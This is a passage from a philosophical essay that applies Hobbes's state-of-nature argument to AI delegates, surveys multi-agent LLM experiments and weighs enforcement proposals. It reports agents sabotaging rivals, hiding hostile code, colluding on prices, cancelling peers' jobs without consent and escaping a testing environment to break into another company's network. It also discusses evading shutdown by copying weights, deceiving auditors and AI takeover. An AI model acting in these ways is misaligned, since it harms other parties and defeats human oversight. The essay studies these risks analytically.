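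Hobbes's premise that everyone may do whatever they judge necessary to survive is also weaker for delegates, because they act for others. A delegate has no life of its own at stake in Hobbes's sense, and it acts under a commission that Krier would limit by law and by the provider's terms. It might still attack if its principal authorised it or its limits failed, but it couldn't claim a general right to attack whenever it judged itself in danger.

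### Delegates that share a model

Unlike the enemies Hobbes described, millions of delegates might run on the same underlying model. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies players who cooperate if they are similar enough, and notes that a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy resembles Newcomb's problem. There, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind a second box containing a smaller sum. Taking both boxes can't change what is in the closed box, yet people who take both usually find it empty.

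A delegate facing its near-copy is in a similar position. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *s* that the other will choose whatever it chooses. In the householder's prisoner's dilemma, its expected payoff is then 1.5*s* − 0.5 if it holds fire and 1.5 − 1.5*s* if it shoots, so holding fire looks better when *s* is above two thirds. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to hold fire, since the delegate's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Most of the debate is about exact copies, whereas delegates with different principals and information would be only partly alike.

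Sharing a model could also help defenders. Two delegates that search for flaws in the same way tend to find the same ones, so the one that searches and repairs first leaves the other little to exploit. But any flaw they both miss is in every copy, so an outsider who finds it could attack them all. If the model tends to mistake some harmless event for an attack, all the copies may make that mistake at once.

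### Bargains and sudden gains in power

Goldstein uses another theory of war, which starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want. He applied it to war between AI and humanity, so parts of it don't apply to delegates acting for people. Suppose two parties dispute a resource worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resource. Each can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 0.4. If they fight anyway, something must have stopped them from making or trusting such a deal.

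One possible obstacle is a failure of information. If each party thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks AIs and humans would often disagree about their chances in this way, because they reason differently, AI abilities are hard to measure, and neither has fought such a war before. Two delegates would probably reason more alike, especially if they shared a model. But they would still have no past wars to learn from, and each would have a reason to bluff about its strength.

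Goldstein's second obstacle is a lack of focal points. These are obvious lines, such as a river or a ban on nuclear weapons, where enemies can stop without negotiating. They work best when both sides have something similar to protect, and AIs may have no cities or civilians to match humanity's. Delegates are better placed to find such a line because each has a principal who can die. They could all recognise "never harm a principal" as a line, though they might disagree about whether shutting down a hospital's computers crosses it.

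The third obstacle, a shift in power, is the most serious for delegates. Suppose the disputed resource yields 1 a year for ten years, and war would cut that yield by a fifth for good. Two delegates are equally strong today, but next year one of them will receive an upgrade that raises its chance of winning to 90%. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to the other delegate. If it waits, it can get at most the whole yield of 1 this year. After the upgrade, its rival has to offer it only as much as it could expect from war, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a year, or 0.72 over the remaining nine years. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.72, so it attacks now.

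The weaker delegate in this example fears the terms it will have to accept later. Neither delegate fears an attack today or is mistaken about anything. This preventive motive differs from the one Hobbes described in *De Cive*, which came from uncertainty about who would win a future fight. Here the outcome of that fight is in little doubt, and the weaker delegate attacks because it knows this. Better information about intentions wouldn't help unless it covered what the stronger delegate will want after its upgrade.

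The incentive to attack now depends heavily on how fast strength shifts. If the same loss of strength were spread evenly over the remaining nine years, the declining delegate's chance of winning next year would still be about 46%. Waiting a year could be worth up to 1 + 0.456 × 0.8 × 9, or about 4.3, which is better than fighting now. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that bargaining can often keep the peace when power shifts gradually. Goldstein adds that AI may improve in sudden jumps, or quickly by improving itself.

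A binding promise would also remove the rival's motive to attack first. If the rising delegate could commit itself to an even division for all ten years, peace would be worth 5 to its rival and war only 4. But the upgraded delegate would be a different program from the one that made the promise, so the promise would have to bind every later version, and inspecting today's code wouldn't be enough. A deal about the upgrades themselves would be even harder to make, because any concession on computing power also changes who would win the next dispute.

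The table sets out how each premise fares when delegates replace Hobbes's people. The last row is an addition to his list.

| Premise | For delegates | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **The weakest can destroy the strongest** | Undetermined | The weak may keep a small chance of doing fatal harm, but a large enough gap in computing power would remove it |
| **One attack can be final** | Weaker | Delegates can restore themselves from backups, though their principals can't |
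| **No one can be sure of another's intentions** | Undetermined | Delegates could read each other's code, but not yet prove that it is the only code running |
| **Striking first is the best defence** | Undetermined | It depends on the times needed for attack and defence, and on the lag |
| **Some seek conquest** | Stronger | Delegates meet more strangers, and an aggressive principal can run many copies |
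| **Everyone may do what survival seems to need** | Weaker | A delegate acts within limits and has no life of its own to protect |
| **Power can shift suddenly** | Stronger | An upgrade can make waiting worse than fighting, even when neither side plans to attack today |

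## Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can't yet experiment on superintelligent delegates, but they have begun to put ordinary AI agents into situations like the ones Hobbes described. The agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In some experiments they play simple games in which they can attack or hold back. In others they work with shared resources and can get in one another's way.

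### Attack or do nothing

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave pairs of agents a choice close to the one facing Schelling's householder and burglar. In each round, both agents simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends when either attacks. A game without an attack stops after ten rounds, but the agents don't know how long it will last and can't communicate. Chupilkin also tested three variations, which added a third agent, told two agents that there would be exactly ten rounds, or let two agents send messages. Each of four models played all four versions 20 times, for 320 games in total.

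The table gives the share of games that ended in war, meaning at least one agent attacked. The rates for single models are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
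| **All four** | **65%** | **81.3%** | **100%** | **42.5%** |

In 51 of the 52 baseline wars, the attack came in the first round, before either agent had seen the other act. Claude Sonnet started no wars in the baseline, so not all language models strike first when they can.

The payoffs make it hard to tell why the other models attacked. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking a peaceful opponent is best and being attacked while peaceful is worst. The agents could therefore attack out of fear, for gain or both. In one game, GPT-5 gave a reason based on fear, writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". This is the maximin rule that Eggers attributes to Hobbes's moderates. In another game, GPT-5 wrote that attacking was better whatever the other agent did. Chupilkin warns that such explanations don't directly show how a model decides. Ranking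 mutual peace first would turn the game into an assurance game, and any remaining attacks would be much better evidence of fear.

In its baseline games, Sonnet reasoned, much like Taylor, that many rounds of peace may be worth more than one successful attack. A known end removes this reason for holding back, because agents can reason backwards from the last round, when an attack has no later consequences for the attacker. War broke out in the first round in 60 of the 80 games with a known end, and even Sonnet's games all ended in war. In Abbink and colleagues' arms-race game, the same backward reasoning leads to peace, so better reasoning can make agents more peaceful or more warlike, depending on what they gain by attacking.

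A third agent made war more likely partly because it was one more agent that might attack. If the agents had attacked independently of each other, and as readily in threes as in pairs, about 71% of the three-agent games would have ended in war. The actual rate was ten percentage points higher, mostly because Sonnet's agents, which never attacked in pairs, fought in six of their 20 three-agent games.

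Allowing messages seems to have reduced the number of wars, but what the agents wrote can't have been the main reason. Each agent sent its message along with its choice, and the other agent could read it only in later rounds. The number of wars in the first round still fell from 51 to 33, before anyone had received a message, and each version had only one more war after that. Perhaps the prospect of talking made the models more willing to wait, or the mention of messages made the game look cooperative. The experiment doesn't test Baliga and Sjöström's theory of messages, in which the players talk before they act.

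Some agents used their messages to propose rules. One GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without announcing it a round in advance. Such a promise would remove the reason for preemption if it were binding, but none of the game's four versions had an enforcer. The experiment therefore can't show whether a penalty would have stopped the attacks. As a next step, Chupilkin suggests adding institutions that enforce or verify commitments.

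### A turf war

Agents in another experiment had real tools for sabotage. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes giving three copies of one model incompatible orders. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The experimenters let them work for four hours and ran the test 120 times with each model.

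Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and disguised hostile code as another agent's work. One agent planned to pass off its own program as a rival's so that the rival's scripts would not kill it.

This is the best example so far of AI agents acting out Hobbes's chapter 13. The agents had nothing against one another, and each was following an instruction that would have been harmless on its own. But the software could end up in only one language, so they couldn't all succeed, and they mistook each other's work for hostility. Striking first was also an advantage, because an agent that had lost its access couldn't retaliate. One agent considered locking out the other two because it thought the alternative was "an infinite deploy war".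 Hobbes would have recognised this as anticipation, although competition started the quarrel and distrust made it worse.

How the wars ended varied by model. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, one of the most capable models tested, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents worked out that their orders conflicted, removed their malicious code, sometimes apologised, and asked for a human to intervene. In some runs with the Mythos models, an agent first locked the others out and later restored their access.

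In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament to find which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its rivals accepted the result and gave up. The tournament decided one dispute without giving anyone power over anything else. This is modest evidence against the view that capable agents need a ruler to stop a fight. The agents shared a model, which probably made agreement easier, and they could expect a human to have the last word. They also had nothing to lose by giving up. Their principals might have lost a good deal, and a person would have reason to complain if her delegate surrendered her claim after losing a contest she never agreed to.

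Agents that run on the same model don't necessarily cooperate. Anthropic had such agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. The argument that near-copies should cooperate because they make similar choices only works if each agent takes that similarity into account, and these agents apparently didn't.

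Agents can also harm one another without being hostile. In another of the company's tests, agents shared a queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Cooperation between agents can be a problem too. Agents selling the same product, each told to maximise its own profit, used a private channel to agree on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny. This resembles Cowen's worry that protection agencies able to keep the peace together could also fix prices.

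### One agent each or one for everybody

Most people's delegates would spend their time on bookings and budgets, where attacks are less likely than muddle. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving a group whose members want different things from a shared resource. In one, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. In the other, a single agent called a coordinator serves everybody. The tests covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. These are the results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome:

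| Setting | What the users share | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research jobs** | An overnight computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| **Software release** | Time on testing machines | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| **Clinic** | A fully booked calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

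Most of the failures came from inaction or poor coordination. As the research teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents at the clinic often offered an urgent patient a place on a waiting list or a later day when they should have moved somebody's routine appointment. Personal assistants often placed the group's order before reading a message that would have changed it. The message was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases it hadn't arrived when the agent ordered.

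Some agents did interfere with others. In the computing test, agents on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled a peer's jobs, or cut them to nothing, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode without consent. The figure was 0.59 for Sonnet 5 and zero for Opus 5. Another Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgments against a human's. Cancelling a job frees part of the shared budget, so these agents had a reason to interfere even if they did not fear their peers. Teams where this happened usually did more valuable work than other teams in the same scenario, so some agents may have been making the hard choices that a coordinator would have made, though without anyone's authority.

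Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. In one version, only the lead had tools that could change a job, while in another it could only give advice. Both kinds of lead improved the results at every team size. When the experimenters also told the lead to rank the jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

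A coordinator replaces the other agents, so it has none to rule. A sovereign, by contrast, has to threaten people who keep their own aims and might resist. The coordinator is more like the representative in chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, but it has no power to coerce. It does better mainly because one agent can see all the requests and weigh them together, but users no longer have their own delegates.

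The lead that held all the tools had some of a sovereign's power, but the advisory lead's success suggests that the teams didn't need a lead with that power. At the clinic, separate agents did well without any lead once they had clearer instructions, such as never to send an urgent patient away without a same-day appointment. They booked patients successfully in 95% of cases with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's results.

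Exclusive power didn't help the personal assistants. When the experimenters reran failed episodes and let only one lead agent place the order, the request survived about as often as in a plain rerun (47% against 46% for Opus 5). A rule built into the ordering system, which blocked any order until the agent placing it had read its messages, saved the request in 73% of the failed Opus 5 episodes. The rule applied to every agent and gave none of them authority over the others.

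These results are good evidence that many coordination failures can be fixed without an enforcer. They don't show that delegates could do without one if somebody wanted to attack. An adviser can tell agents which job matters most, but an agent that wants to wreck a rival's work can ignore the advice.

### Agents that read each other's code

Programs that can read each other's code can in theory make peace without a ruler, but this was hard in practice for hand-written programs. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament could read their opponents' source code, but the top finishers ignored it because their rivals' attempts to analyse code were so unreliable.

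Language models read code much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when they hid the programs' names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Even at 88%, a delegate would misjudge about one program in eight, which is too many when it is deciding whether to lower its guard. A real rival might also write its code to fool the reader.

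Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent could study its opponent's program from the previous round and rewrite its own. Some agents had orders to maximise their score honestly, some to deceive when it helped, and some only to maximise their score. The deceptive agents took only moderate advantage of the honest ones. After the first round, the programs made much less use of the opponent's code, and the agents relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds. Their simplest successful programs copied the opponent's last move. Hume's neighbours could have used the same strategy without knowing each other's intentions.

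One simulation let the more successful types of agent spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the honest type and the deceptive type were each stable once common enough. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that pursued only their own score took over. Transparency therefore allowed more than one outcome, as the theory predicts. The experiments also guaranteed that the code an agent saw was the code that ran, which delegates can't yet prove.

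In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model reads both and works out how they apply to each other. This should make it easier to recognise when two strategies would cooperate with each other. But the players have to trust the model's interpretation, so they again have a judge, though one with very little power.

### Rulers, judges and fines

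In *Escaping the State of Nature*, the oldest of these experiments, Long (2019) tried to reproduce Hobbes's remedy with simple programs that learn by trial and error. Such programs often fail to cooperate when betrayal brings an immediate reward. Long let them take account of how their opponents learn, and also let them vote for a sovereign that could change the reward for each action. They then learned to cooperate. The vote is the more interesting part of this result, since a sovereign that controls everyone's rewards can easily make cooperation worthwhile.

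Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-3.5, a language model that is now far out of date. Nine agents each started with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. They could farm, trade or rob one another. An agent facing a robber could either fight back or give in and become the robber's permanent subordinate. In one typical run, all the agents were under a single ruler by day 21. Over 85 runs, robberies fell from 39% of all actions before there was a single ruler to about 4% afterwards, while farming rose from 48% to 74%.

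The prompts prescribed much of what happened. They told the agents to be suspicious of strangers, to value glory above their lives, to rob when they had less than one unit of food, and to ignore ethics. They also told agents to give in only after losing many times to the same robber, and told subordinates never to resist or attack their superior.

The rules also pushed the agents towards a single ruler. When a superior gave in to another agent, all its subordinates went with it, and no agent could leave. The number of independent agents could fall but never rise, so after eight submissions only one was left. But agents that could remember only the previous day gave in much less readily, and in some runs they never came under one ruler. The fall in robbery in *Artificial Leviathan* illustrates Hobbes's theory but is weak evidence for it, because Hobbes needed to explain why people would obey,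 and the experiment took away the subordinates' freedom to disobey.

More recent experiments let agents choose whether to have enforcement. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents decide each round whether to join a group whose members can punish one another or a group without punishment, and then how much of their 20 tokens to put into a common pool. A member can spend one token to take three from somebody who contributed too little. This is Locke's state of nature, in which everyone may punish. Because punishing uses up a token, each agent would prefer to leave it to the others, a weakness Locke didn't dwell on. Models trained to reason at length before answering tended to become free-riders in this game.

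Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, come closest to testing enforcement without a sovereign. They put six models through four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting at the others' expense. In the unmodified games, every model defected throughout. The experimenters then tried four remedies: repeated play with the same partner, play with changing partners whose records the agents could see, contracts, and a mediator. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play became much less effective when agents met a variety of partners.

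In the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval*, a simple contract is enough to make cooperation the better choice for each player, whatever the other does. Without a contract, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects will pay the other 1.5. If the other player cooperates, defecting now yields 1.5, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. If the other player defects, cooperating yields 1.5 in compensation, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Any payment above 1 has the same effect.

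A mediator acts only for players who choose to delegate their decision to it, and it announces its plan beforehand. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than staying out, because a player who delegates can't be left as the only cooperator. Hobbes's founding covenant also depends on the others joining, but players who use a mediator give up only one decision and can refuse without punishment.

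Tewolde and colleagues also found that cooperation under these remedies became more common in simulations where the more successful models spread, so it didn't depend on the models being kind. But it did require software that always carried out the payments and the mediator's plan. A contract between delegates would need equally reliable enforcement, and a later payment can't compensate a victim who didn't survive the attack.

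Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write their own laws. Five agents fish a shared lake for up to twelve rounds, and an agent that can't cover its needs drops out permanently. After each catch, they can propose laws, written as short programs, that limit catches, impose penalties, share out savings or exile a member. If a majority approves a law, the software enforces it in every later round. Rehm counted a community as a success if it lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving.

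When there were enough fish for everyone, the success rate was 75% with the power to make laws and 52.5% without it, although the difference could be due to chance once Rehm allowed for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four, laws raised the rate only from zero to 2.5%. The agents often proposed exiling someone but almost always voted against it if they could see who it would be.

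Rehm then let one agent, called the dictator, pass laws without a vote. Six communities out of 40 succeeded, compared with one under majority rule. This gives some support to Hobbes's view that a group in which everyone follows their own judgment will fail in an emergency, though the numbers are too small to rule out chance. Two other changes did at least as well without a dictator. When the agents could reason longer before proposing and voting, eleven communities succeeded, all after removing members. Eleven also succeeded when the community started with a treasury holding about a quarter of what five agents need for twelve rounds, and ten of them kept all five members. The treasury worked by relieving the scarcity, which Eggers thinks is what starts Hobbes's war.

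In Rehm's experiment, the software enforced the dictator's laws and the majority's laws equally well. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using a common power and can't show what happens without one. The agents also had no way to attack each other except by passing a law.

### How far the results reach

Greater intelligence should prevent some of these failures. A superintelligent delegate would presumably read its messages before ordering dinner and wouldn't leave a patient without an appointment because it expected another agent to act. But intelligence wouldn't make incompatible instructions compatible, or make restraint the better strategy in a game that rewards attack more. The turf war and Chupilkin's games are therefore more relevant to superintelligent delegates than most of the mistakes in *Worse Together*.

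It isn't clear whether more capable models are more or less likely to fight. Tewolde and colleagues cite several findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less, whereas Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce in the turf war. These results may be compatible, because a more capable agent may see sooner both that defecting is the best reply in a prisoner's dilemma played once and that a fight nobody can win is bad for everyone in it. If so, superintelligent delegates would respond even more closely to what they gained or lost by attacking, so a reliable penalty would work well on them. But companies also train models to be more or less aggressive, and these experiments can't separate the effects of training from those of intelligence.

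The attack rates do not predict how often delegates would fight. In Rehm's tests, one sentence of framing raised agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. In Chupilkin's tests, adding one fact about the number of rounds took Sonnet from no wars to war in every game. Comparisons between versions of the same experiment are more reliable, as they are with human volunteers, but the agents in these tests had at most imaginary users to protect.

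The experiments can still refute sweeping claims on either side. Sonnet's peaceful games show that agents without a ruler don't always attack, even when they would gain by it. The turf war shows that loyal agents with harmless orders from people who want no conflict can still end up sabotaging one another.

None of these experiments combines mutual fear with a penalty for attacking in a game where peace is the best outcome for everyone. Chupilkin's design could do this with a few changes to the prompt. The experimenter would rank mutual peace first and fine any agent that attacked, then vary the fine and the chance of being caught. The experimenter could also tell both agents that one of them would be upgraded in the fifth round, which would test the preventive motive that none of these games includes.

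## What kind of common power the argument would justify

A penalty can keep delegates from attacking one another only if something can impose it, and at the moment something usually can. In a recent incident, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's internal testing environment, reached the open internet and broke into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's knowledge or approval. But the agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have cut the power as a last resort.

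Delegates that run on one company's servers are not in a state of nature with each other, because the company can stop any of them and itself answers to courts and police. But two delegates on rival companies' servers have no common superior except a government, which may take months to act. If an agent copied its weights to several cloud providers and earned the money to pay for them, no single provider could shut it down. It would still need money and computing power, so banks and cloud companies could punish it by refusing to deal with it, if they could identify it.

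### Courts, trade and coalitions

Krier would leave enforcement mostly to the state. If a delivery company's agent agrees to pay a street's residents for the company's fumes and the company then refuses to pay, a court has to make it. Some future technology might also let one person easily build a nuclear weapon or create a devastating pathogen. No price would make that acceptable, so Krier wants the state to forbid it outright.

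A state that relies on punishment has to find punishments that work on software. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, lists disabling an agent, removing it from a register, banning it from certain activities, confiscating its assets, and modifying or destroying it. He doubts these would be enough. Companies may not want to build in sanctions that lose them business. Agents more capable than people may be impossible to disable, and their motives may be so unlike ours that the threat of punishment doesn't deter them.

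Personal delegates should be easier to deter than other agents, because a court can punish the people they act for. A delegate loyal to its principal has a reason to avoid anything that would get her fined or imprisoned, even if it is indifferent to its own deletion. But the court has to establish whose delegate it was, and it may punish a principal who didn't know what her delegate was doing.

Kolt's alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a working legal system treat the law as a standard for their own conduct instead of merely calculating the risk of punishment. Agents with this attitude would obey even when nobody was watching, so an enforcer would only have to deal with the exceptions. But nobody knows how to build such an agent reliably, and it is hard to distinguish from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

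Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider a harder case, in which AIs have their own goals and people would like to switch them off. In their model, peace is worth 3,000 to each side and mutual attack 1,000, while a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and nothing to the victim. Threatening these AIs with punishment achieves little, because they already expect people to disable or destroy them. A contract not to destroy each other also fails, because the victim of a breach would no longer exist to sue.

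They propose giving AIs the rights that corporations already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Many small trades would then make peace worth more than conquest. Their payoffs can show how much trade this would take, in a simple extension of the model. Suppose that future trade adds *t* to what each side gets from mutual peace and nothing to any other outcome. Once *t* is above 2,000, a side that is sure of peace no longer gains by attacking. But a side that is sure of being attacked still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, so fear can still start a war. Holding back is better only if the probability of being attacked is below

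(*t* − 2,000)/(*t* − 1,000).

This is one half when trade is worth 3,000 and 90% when it is worth 11,000.

Salib and Goldstein also consider a lesser protection, such as a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. With their payoffs, such a right can work if the law makes people leave an exploited AI with 1,500 and keep 3,500, because the AI then does better by obeying than by rebelling. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right can keep the peace. The AI needs at least 1,000 to obey, so people would get at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Such a right only moves value from one side to the other, whereas trade benefits both.

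Delegates wouldn't need new rights for trade to discourage war, because their principals can already own property, trade and sue. But trade would protect valuable customers much better than people with nothing to sell, so the poorest principals would still depend on the courts.

Some proposals rely more on AIs to restrain other AIs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described an "AI Leviathan" in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Cooperative AIs and consenting people would band together against any AI that exploited others. The model is what anthropologists call a reverse-dominance hierarchy, in which the members of a group combine to restrain a bully, so no single member has to be stronger than all the rest. Hendrycks concedes that the coalition isn't foolproof and could collude against humans. His account of evolution makes this a serious worry, because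 groups whose members are kind to each other are often vicious to outsiders, and AIs would have more in common with one another than with people.

In a 2006 essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more general kind of common power, which he called a "singleton". He defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a world government, a dictator or a dominant AI. It might be cruel or kind, and it might do almost nothing except stop attacks. In every case, it meets Hobbes's condition that the common power is subject to none of the parties.

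| Proposal | Who enforces | Means | Who could remove the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Krier's state** | Courts and police, partly automated | Fines, criminal penalties, bans on catastrophic acts | Voters, if the government accepts the result |
| **Kolt's sanctions on agents** | Officials, or AI agents working for them | Shutdown, confiscation, loss of registration | Whoever controls the enforcing agents |
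| **Salib and Goldstein's economic rights** | Courts and trading partners | Damages and lost trade | Legislators, who could also repeal the rights |
| **Hendrycks's AI Leviathan** | A coalition of AIs and consenting people | Joint force against attackers | Its own members, if enough of them leave |
| **Bostrom's singleton** | The highest agency | Enough force to defeat any threat to itself | No outsider |

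### How much power fear can justify

In the earlier worked example, everyone attacks when there is no enforcer, but a penalty of about a sixth of a victim's loss is enough to keep the peace. To impose that penalty, an enforcer has to notice attacks, work out who made them and take something the attacker can't protect. It doesn't need authority over religion, opinions or most trade.

Hobbes would reply that even these few powers tend to grow. Somebody has to monitor computers to notice attacks on them, decide whether a delegate attacked its neighbour or only defended itself, and pay for all this. He would be right that an enforcer needs a judge and a budget, but Kavka's reply about divided powers applies here too. For example, several companies could hold the power to suspend delegates and use it only after a court's verdict.

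A better Hobbesian reply is that penalties must work on the strongest attacker, and a superintelligent delegate with enough resources could defeat a weak police force. The enforcer does need to be stronger than any attacker and its likely allies, but it can be far weaker than everyone combined. Suppose that 1,000 equal delegates each pledge 1% of their computing power to a joint defence. The pool is ten times as strong as any one delegate but has only 1% of their total strength, so it can punish a lone attacker but can't conquer the society. Strength may not add up so neatly in a real cyberattack, and the arrangement also requires power to be widely spread. If one delegate controlled half of all the computing power, only an enforcer nearly as strong as a sovereign could restrain it.

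Sudden shifts in power could justify a somewhat stronger enforcer. A delegate may attack now because its rival's next upgrade will leave it helpless, and no penalty smaller than the loss it expects will deter it. The enforcer might have to control the timing of upgrades, for instance by making companies release them to everyone at once. This would give it real but limited power over the companies.

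Catastrophic weapons could justify a much stronger common power. A fine won't deter somebody who is willing to die with the victims, and no damages can make up for a pandemic, so the state has to prevent the attack. This may require watching closely what people do with their delegates. Krier is worried about people who want to do terrible harm, and they would be dangerous even if all the other delegates trusted one another completely, so the reason for this surveillance has little to do with diffidence. A government that claims these powers should defend them as protection against predation and limit them to the few technologies that make such harm possible.

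The need for reliable penalties can also be used to justify more control than the argument from fear supports. The argument requires near-perfect enforcement only against attacks, but Kolt warns that superhuman enforcers could catch every other offence too, however minor. Perfect enforcement of every law would make civil disobedience almost impossible, and could punish people before they had a chance to challenge a bad law in court.

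### A ruler that needs nobody

Hobbes wanted his sovereign to be too strong for any subject to resist. Locke thought such a ruler more dangerous than the neighbours he restrained, and Hampton argued that subjects could always take back the power they had lent him. Hampton's point works for human kings, because a king has little power once his soldiers and tax collectors stop obeying him. An AI enforcer with its own robots, factories and power stations wouldn't lose much power if people stopped obeying it.

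Krier admits that contracts with a sovereign have no outside enforcer, so the sovereign can always break them. He hopes that public prices and automated audits will make theft by officials easy to see and so politically damaging. These checks are sensible for a government that can lose an election, but they are little help against an enforcer that can ignore the auditors. A superintelligent enforcer might also deceive them.

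Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, offers a more hopeful argument. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants the zinc they produce. If people can punish theft without losing too much themselves, it trades with them. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, it takes only part of the zinc, because people would otherwise move to a rival's territory. If it has no rivals and nobody can leave, it still taxes people at a rate that keeps them working, because those who lose everything have little reason to go on producing.

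This last case is the closest to Hobbes's sovereign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seizing everything brings the ruler 10 units of zinc this year and 1 in every later year, while taxing brings 4 every year. Let δ be the value the ruler places now on one unit of zinc a year from now. Taxing is worth 4/(1 − δ) in total and seizing is worth 10 + δ/(1 − δ), so taxing is better when δ is above two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can restore itself from backups and has no natural lifespan. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if punishment, escape and patience all fail.

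The argument depends on people's work remaining worth more to the ruler than the resources they use. Suppose that after seizing everything, the ruler could use people's land, metal and electricity to get 5 a year instead of 1. Seizing is then worth 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ), which is always more than taxing is worth. The advantage of seizing grows with the ruler's patience, from 15 when δ is 0.9 to 105 when δ is 0.99, because a patient ruler cares more about the later years in which it will have the land to itself.

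Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence could make zinc more efficiently than people can, it might have better uses for its computing power and so leave making zinc to people. That could be true for a long time. But people could have work to do under comparative advantage even if that work were worth less than the land and energy they need to stay alive.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers how a human elite that controls the AI might make the same calculation. Rulers have always needed other people as workers and soldiers, and he thinks this dependence helped sustain democratic institutions. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, the elite would have no economic reason to pay for schools or a basic income, and might even see no reason for most people to exist. Carvalho presents this as a small risk of a terrible outcome,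 but he thinks competition with AI could make it more likely by discouraging people from learning new skills, which would steadily reduce the value of their comparative advantage.

A ruler that depends on people at first may later stop depending on them. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), natural selection among AIs can favour lineages that need people less, even if that need originally made the AIs helpful. AIs might still do some useful things for people, but not enough to prevent human decline as AIs became more abundant.

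Even where Thompson's argument succeeds, it shows only that people would be safe from ruin. He says that it applies to enslavement, since a patient slave-owner provides food, healthcare and education as far as they increase output. Hobbes made a similar but milder claim, that rulers draw their strength from the vigour of their subjects. Delegates' principals would have good reason to prefer a moderately dangerous anarchy to a master that kept them healthy for its own profit.

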